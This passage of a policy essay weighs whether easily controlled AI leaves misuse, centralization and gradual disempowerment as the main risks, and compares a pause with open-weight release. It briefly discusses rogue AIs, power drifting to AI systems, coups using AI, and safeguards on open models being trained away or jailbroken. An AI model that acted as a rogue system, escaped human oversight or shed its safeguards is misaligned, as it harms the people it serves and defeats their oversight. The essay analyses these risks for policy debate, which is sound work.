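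One commenter replied that the profit motive would help, because a company that loses control of its AI suffers heavy losses and gains nothing. This is a good reason to expect companies to fix everyday failures, but a weaker one when the failure is rare and would mostly harm other people. It also doesn't apply to people who build AI for reasons other than profit.

Another commenter doubted Belrose's reply that good AIs would keep rogue ones in check. The commenter put the odds at roughly 50–50, citing the conquistadors, who overthrew civilizations roughly equal to their own. Belrose answered that, judging by human history, the chance of doom from one actor's decision is far below 50%. That may be right, but a chance far below 50% could still be 10%, which is ten times the essay's figure of 1%.

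Seth Herd, who also works on alignment, objected more broadly in the same discussion that existential risk would not fall to anywhere near 1% even if alignment were easy. He argued that if many people have access to powerful AI, someone will make a mistake or use it destructively on purpose, "probably rather quickly".

A reply to Herd argued that the outcome depends on the "alignment tax", the ability an AI loses by being kept safe. If the tax is small and responsible people have more computing power, their AIs can outmatch the unrestrained ones, but if it is large, people eventually lose. Herd agreed that the tax was crucial. His forecast of a quick disaster therefore depends on both wide access and how well everyone else can defend themselves.

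Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate excludes misuse, so Herd's case of a destructive user doesn't contradict it, though his case of a careless one might. In effect, Herd supports their view that people become the main danger, but he denies that this should comfort anyone. He fears what will happen if many people have powerful AI, while Pope fears what will happen if only a few do.

### Losing influence without a takeover

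The argument also depends on misuse and centralization being the only risks left once misalignment is ruled out. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger outside all three categories. In its scenario, people gradually lose their influence as AI replaces them, even though nobody abuses AI and no AI plots against anyone.

They argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because both need people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for labor has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. States need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work, income no longer goes mainly to workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to care whether its citizens have a say. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose out to faster rivals. This might look like prosperity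 for a long time, with high growth and people living comfortably, even as they become less and less able to decide anything.

Power might become centralized in a few owners, but Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could pass to AI systems instead, because people could not follow what so many fast-working systems were doing. They conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues more generally that individually aligned systems can still form a harmful collective.

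Pope had already rejected a related argument, that competition among AIs will select for hostile ones. He compared it to predicting an aircraft carrier's course from the breeze, because developers steer an AI's training far more strongly than selection does. This is a good answer to a claim about what AIs will want, but it doesn't help much against Kulveit and colleagues, who are concerned with pressure on the developers themselves. Every company could have perfect control of its AI and still have to hand over more decisions to it each year to stay in business.

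*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios like theirs rely on AI continuing to advance without interruption while people lose power. That isn't guaranteed, since building AI depends on the same economies and states that are supposed to be changing beyond recognition.

Barak's view of democracy also counts against the scenario. He thinks a permanent underclass is untenable while elections still work, because voters in economic pain would force the government to act. But Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, which would give voters less influence. They also point out that South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments had to start investing in education and the rule of law. If that necessity mattered as much as Kulveit and colleagues think, the right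 to vote may not protect people for long once the state no longer needs them.

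## Do those dangers favor open models over a pause?

Belrose opposes a pause and supports open models, but neither position requires the other. A government could stop companies from training stronger models and still let anyone download the existing ones. It could also let training continue but ban the release of weights.

### Safety research during a pause

Belrose thinks people improve alignment the way they improve other engineering, by building something, watching it fail and correcting it. A pause in 2023 would have confined researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align pretty well. She also doubts that alignment research can make much progress while capabilities research is paused, because advances such as RLHF arguably belong to both.

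Belrose's evidence is the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she calls the last "pause". Alignment researchers at the time had nothing like a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and ran the occasional toy experiment. She thinks this work achieved very little and may have done harm by spreading misleading ideas.

The comparison is imperfect, because if a pause had begun in 2023, researchers could still have studied GPT-4, which nobody understood well. But some of the more worrying findings of 2026 are about abilities that GPT-4 mostly lacked, such as solving hard problems without writing down the reasoning. Researchers could not have studied those abilities during a pause, though doing so would also have been less urgent.

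### Where the work would go

Belrose expects no worldwide agreement, because any country that stayed out or cheated would gain enormous economic and military advantages. Belrose predicts that if only some Western countries paused, the least cautious researchers would join laboratories in countries that had not, possibly by working remotely. Illegal laboratories would rent computing power abroad. Companies would look for loopholes in the definition of a "frontier" model, and governments outside the agreement would invest heavily to get ahead. Hostility between the two groups of countries could grow enough to cause a war.

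David Manheim thought it mattered how such an effort failed. In a comment on Belrose's post, he argued that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had mostly worked without producing a totalitarian world government, and that he could hardly think of a treaty that had backfired. When another commenter challenged him to name a useful, profitable technology that the world had effectively banned, he named human cloning and CFCs, the industrial chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

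Those are weak precedents for AI, since neither offered a military advantage and industry could replace CFCs at a price. Manheim's better point is that a treaty that falls short of a full pause might still slow the most dangerous projects. Belrose has to show that attempting a pause would do more harm than good. Her predictions are plausible, but she concedes that some are probably wrong.

### Faster jumps afterwards

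Most pause proposals in 2023 covered the training of AI but not research on better chips. Belrose notes that the price-performance of graphics processors, the chips that developers use to train AI, doubled about every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that continued through a pause of *t* years, the same money would buy 2^(t/2.5) times as much computing at the end:

- after 10 years, 2^4 = 16 times as much
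- after 20 years, 2^8 = 256 times as much

If a government then lifted the pause all at once, developers could use the whole improvement immediately. Given her view of sudden jumps, Belrose expects the harm from this "hardware overhang" to outweigh the benefit of the extra years of research. A gradual phase-out would help, but she doubts politicians would manage one.

The size of the overhang depends heavily on the length of the pause. By the same formula, a six-month pause gives 2^0.2, or about 1.15 times as much computing, and a one-year pause gives about 1.32 times. So the overhang is mainly an argument against long pauses that end abruptly, and Manheim complained that nobody was proposing such a pause.

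Belrose's worry about a jump after a pause also fits poorly with the diminishing returns that make her expect smooth progress. In the earlier example, with error proportional to C^−0.1, using 16 times the computing power cuts a model's error by about 24%, and using 256 times cuts it by about 43%. This doesn't refute her worry, because a modest fall in error can make a model much more capable, but the jump would be smaller the more steeply returns diminish.

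### A pause without an end

Belrose's other objection is that a global pause could succeed and lead to permanent tyranny. For this she refers readers to Matthew Barnett, another participant in the debate week, who estimated a 10–50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. Germany's moratorium on nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident was supposed to last three months but became part of a permanent phase-out. An AI pause might also become permanent, since nobody knows how to prove that a new system is safe, and the growing overhang would make governments more nervous each year about lifting it.

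Barnett thinks enforcement would get harder as training got cheaper. Based on one estimate of the brain's computing power, training a human-level AI might eventually take about 10^24 operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. Even if an international ban made chips 1,000% more expensive, ordinary progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Better algorithms had also halved the computing power needed for a given level of image recognition about every nine months. Small teams produce and publish much of that progress, so stopping it would mean policing what researchers write. He concludes that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he admits he is uncertain.

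He is also unsure whether a brief pause would be good or bad, and he would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent. His argument, like Belrose's, depends on misalignment risk being fairly low.

Belrose estimates a 30–40% chance of tyranny if a global pause works, but she thinks a pause is very unlikely to work. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that campaigning for a pause gave it a 5% chance of working. If a working pause had a 35% chance of leading to tyranny, the campaign would add 1.75 percentage points of risk. That is still serious, and about the size of her estimate for misalignment, but far below 35%.

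### Pope on regulation

Pope judges a pause by whom it binds, and he expects a pause that binds all the leading laboratories to reduce centralization. He tentatively guesses that slower hardware progress would also reduce it, since large organizations benefit most from more computing power. Slower hardware progress would shrink the overhang Belrose describes too, although she thinks governments would find hardware much harder to restrict.

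Pope thinks regulation might reduce centralization on average because it will probably be strictest in the countries that are ahead. Countries close to building dangerous AI have the most reason for strict rules, and surveys suggest that people in richer Western countries are more pessimistic about AI. Strict rules there would help countries that are behind. He makes an exception for China, which is optimistic about AI, already advanced in it and authoritarian. Belrose counts the movement of research to places with laxer safety rules as a harm. They may both be right, because that movement could also spread power.

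If AI is easy to control, a pause prevents less misalignment risk. But a reader who accepts everything Belrose and Pope say about control could still want a short, even-handed pause to let others catch up.

Pope worries more about how officials would use their discretion. He imagines a panel that must approve each new use of AI and can refuse on grounds as vague as "appropriateness". Whoever controlled the panel could block anything they disliked, and the agency would have a strong incentive never to admit that anyone had solved alignment. He would let regulators act only on specific safety concerns, defined as narrowly as possible and judged by objective measures. He also wants limits on lasting gaps in access to AI, a way to appeal decisions, a ban on using AI for mass censorship, and a "right to refuse simulation" to protect people from manipulators who build a model of their mind.

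### Licensing in the United States

By 2026 the United States had something close to the discretionary system Pope feared. As Adam Conner recounts in the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a June 2 executive order said it created no mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models. The models returned on July 1. OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few partners at the government's request, and the administration approved a broad launch in July.

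In August the administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for reviewing models before release, but it did not publish the text. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he fears that under secret rules a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model, or delay a company's release to help a competitor. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covers.

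Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites people briefed on the framework, who say it applies to state-of-the-art models with national security risks but does not clearly define either term. This is nearly the opposite of Pope's narrow, measurable criteria. The framework shows that a government can gain a good deal of power over AI without a pause, while companies keep releasing stronger models.

The framework excludes open models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) notes that this could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, so the rules might spread power a little. Voluntary review would not have reached the strongest open models anyway. "China doesn't care about that," a source told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* in August that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.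 Washington had also debated banning them and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

### The case for open weights

Belrose supports open weights and discussed her reasons with the writer Robert Wright in January 2024, in *Inside the Mind of AI*. Two of her written arguments also support open weights. If good AIs keep rogue ones in check, it helps for many people to have good AIs. And if alignment research requires experiments on capable models, researchers outside the big companies need access to those models.

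The benefit to safety research supports open release only up to a point. A commenter on *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* found little sign that safety researchers had used the weights of the largest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They mostly used much smaller models. If that is typical, developers could withhold the weights of their largest models and still provide most of the research benefit.

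Other defenders of open models worry more about concentrated power. Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that restrictions would leave the strongest AI to groups rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, 2025) warns of a "digital feudalism" in which people cannot inspect or adapt the services they depend on. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) thinks that many leaders of AI companies are thoughtful but that good intentions are no substitute for a system of governance. Mozilla gives more everyday examples, such as East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

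Critics mainly object that nobody can undo a release. A company can correct a model on its own servers, or cut off a customer who abuses it, but it cannot recall copies that people have downloaded. Anyone with the weights can also train the safeguards away. This follows rather directly from Belrose and Pope's own premise that full access to a network makes it easy to control, since anyone who downloads the network gets the same access as its developer.

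Jailbreaks also defeat the safeguards on closed models, so open and closed models differ here only in degree. The difference is still large, because a jailbreaker has to get past defenses that the company is monitoring and repairing.

Elizabeth Seger, who had co-written a paper on the subject, questioned on the podcast AXRP (2023) whether releasing models was the right way to spread power. She said that people who talk of "democratizing" AI often just mean sharing models, but they could also mean sharing the profits, or giving more people a say in how companies develop AI and how governments regulate it. Neither of those requires publishing weights.

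More recent proposals often fall between a ban and an exemption. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but says there is no reason to exempt open models from risk-reduction rules. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, whether or not weights count as speech. Much like Pope's narrow criteria, such protections could limit how officials use the power to refuse approval.

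### Weighing power against misuse

Openness could raise or lower the total risk, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the risks that remained in the earlier example once AI was easy to control are those of a world with closed models. Openness halves the risk from centralization, but it raises the risk from misuse because attackers get better tools. It also raises the risk from misalignment slightly, because some people will modify models carelessly.

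| Danger | Closed models | Open models | Open, with more misuse | Open, with power less dispersed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Misuse | 2% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Centralization | 4% | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Total | 7% | 6.5% | 8.5% | 7.5% |

In the second column, openness wins by half a percentage point. If misuse rises to 5% instead of 3%, openness loses by 1.5 points, and it breaks even when misuse is 3.5%. Openness also loses if it cuts centralization only to 3%. A person can therefore agree with Pope that centralization is the largest danger and still oppose open weights, because the choice depends on how much each danger changes. Nobody has measured those changes, so the best available evidence is narrower. It covers how far open models lag behind closed ones and how much people with little computing power can do with the weights.

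### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released, and the gap will keep growing until a better open model appears. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

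The research group Epoch AI found that open models have lagged closed ones by an average of four months on its own index since January 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a longer lag in cybersecurity. Mozilla estimated a lag of about 4.4 months from the length of tasks that models can complete. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in a little under a year, though trends in AI often don't hold for that long.

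Defenders can treat the lag between closed and open models as a warning period. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts it at about six months and argues that, if closed AI is aligned and open AI turns out to be dangerous, the closed systems will have that long to help people prepare. The essay presents human misuse as the bigger concern. In *Some thoughts on open-source AI* (2024), Richard Ngo wanted a lag of a year or two, so by his standard the 2026 lag is already too short. If open models seemed likely to catch up, he favored a mandatory delay before release so that people could first build the new model into their defenses.

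A warning period only helps if defenders use it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reported that defenders had found and fixed security flaws in the Firefox browser, but the open model GLM 5.3 had turned the published fixes into working attacks before users received the update.

The lag also makes the disagreement between Belrose and Pope more concrete. If only the leading closed laboratories had paused in December 2026, the makers of Kimi might have caught up within months. By Pope's reasoning, that would have reduced centralization, while Belrose would see the leading models being built in a country that had not paused.

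### Weights without computing power

Open weights spread less power if only a few organizations can run them at scale. Raschka lists Ergo at 1.1 trillion parameters. Even at one byte per parameter, the weights take up 1.1 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, so most users have to rent machines. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) compares today's AI to the IBM mainframes of the 1960s, which were also large, expensive and useful to the military. Computers became a tool of personal liberation only after hobbyists and companies made small, cheap ones.

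Suppose a government can run a million copies of a model and a citizens' group can run a hundred. Publishing the weights gives both sides the same model, but the government can still run 10,000 times as many copies. If power comes from replacing soldiers and civil servants, as in the coup scenarios that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, this difference matters more than who has the weights. Open weights also don't give outsiders access to models that a company keeps for itself, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

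Open models do help against some abuses. A government cannot easily cut off people who already have a copy, and a company cannot secretly change that copy's behavior. Users can choose between hosts, and outsiders can check the model for hidden loyalties. The hardware trend that Belrose cites in arguing against a pause also helps. If price-performance keeps doubling every 2.5 years, running a given model will cost a sixteenth as much in ten years. But costs will fall at the same rate for the largest organizations, so they will keep their relative advantage unless something else limits it.

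Open models might also slow the leading developers. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, called open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) disputes this, and Ball is not a neutral party, since his employer sells access to closed models. If he is right, the open models that Belrose supports would do part of what a pause is meant to do, without a global authority to enforce it or a date on which everyone resumes development at once.
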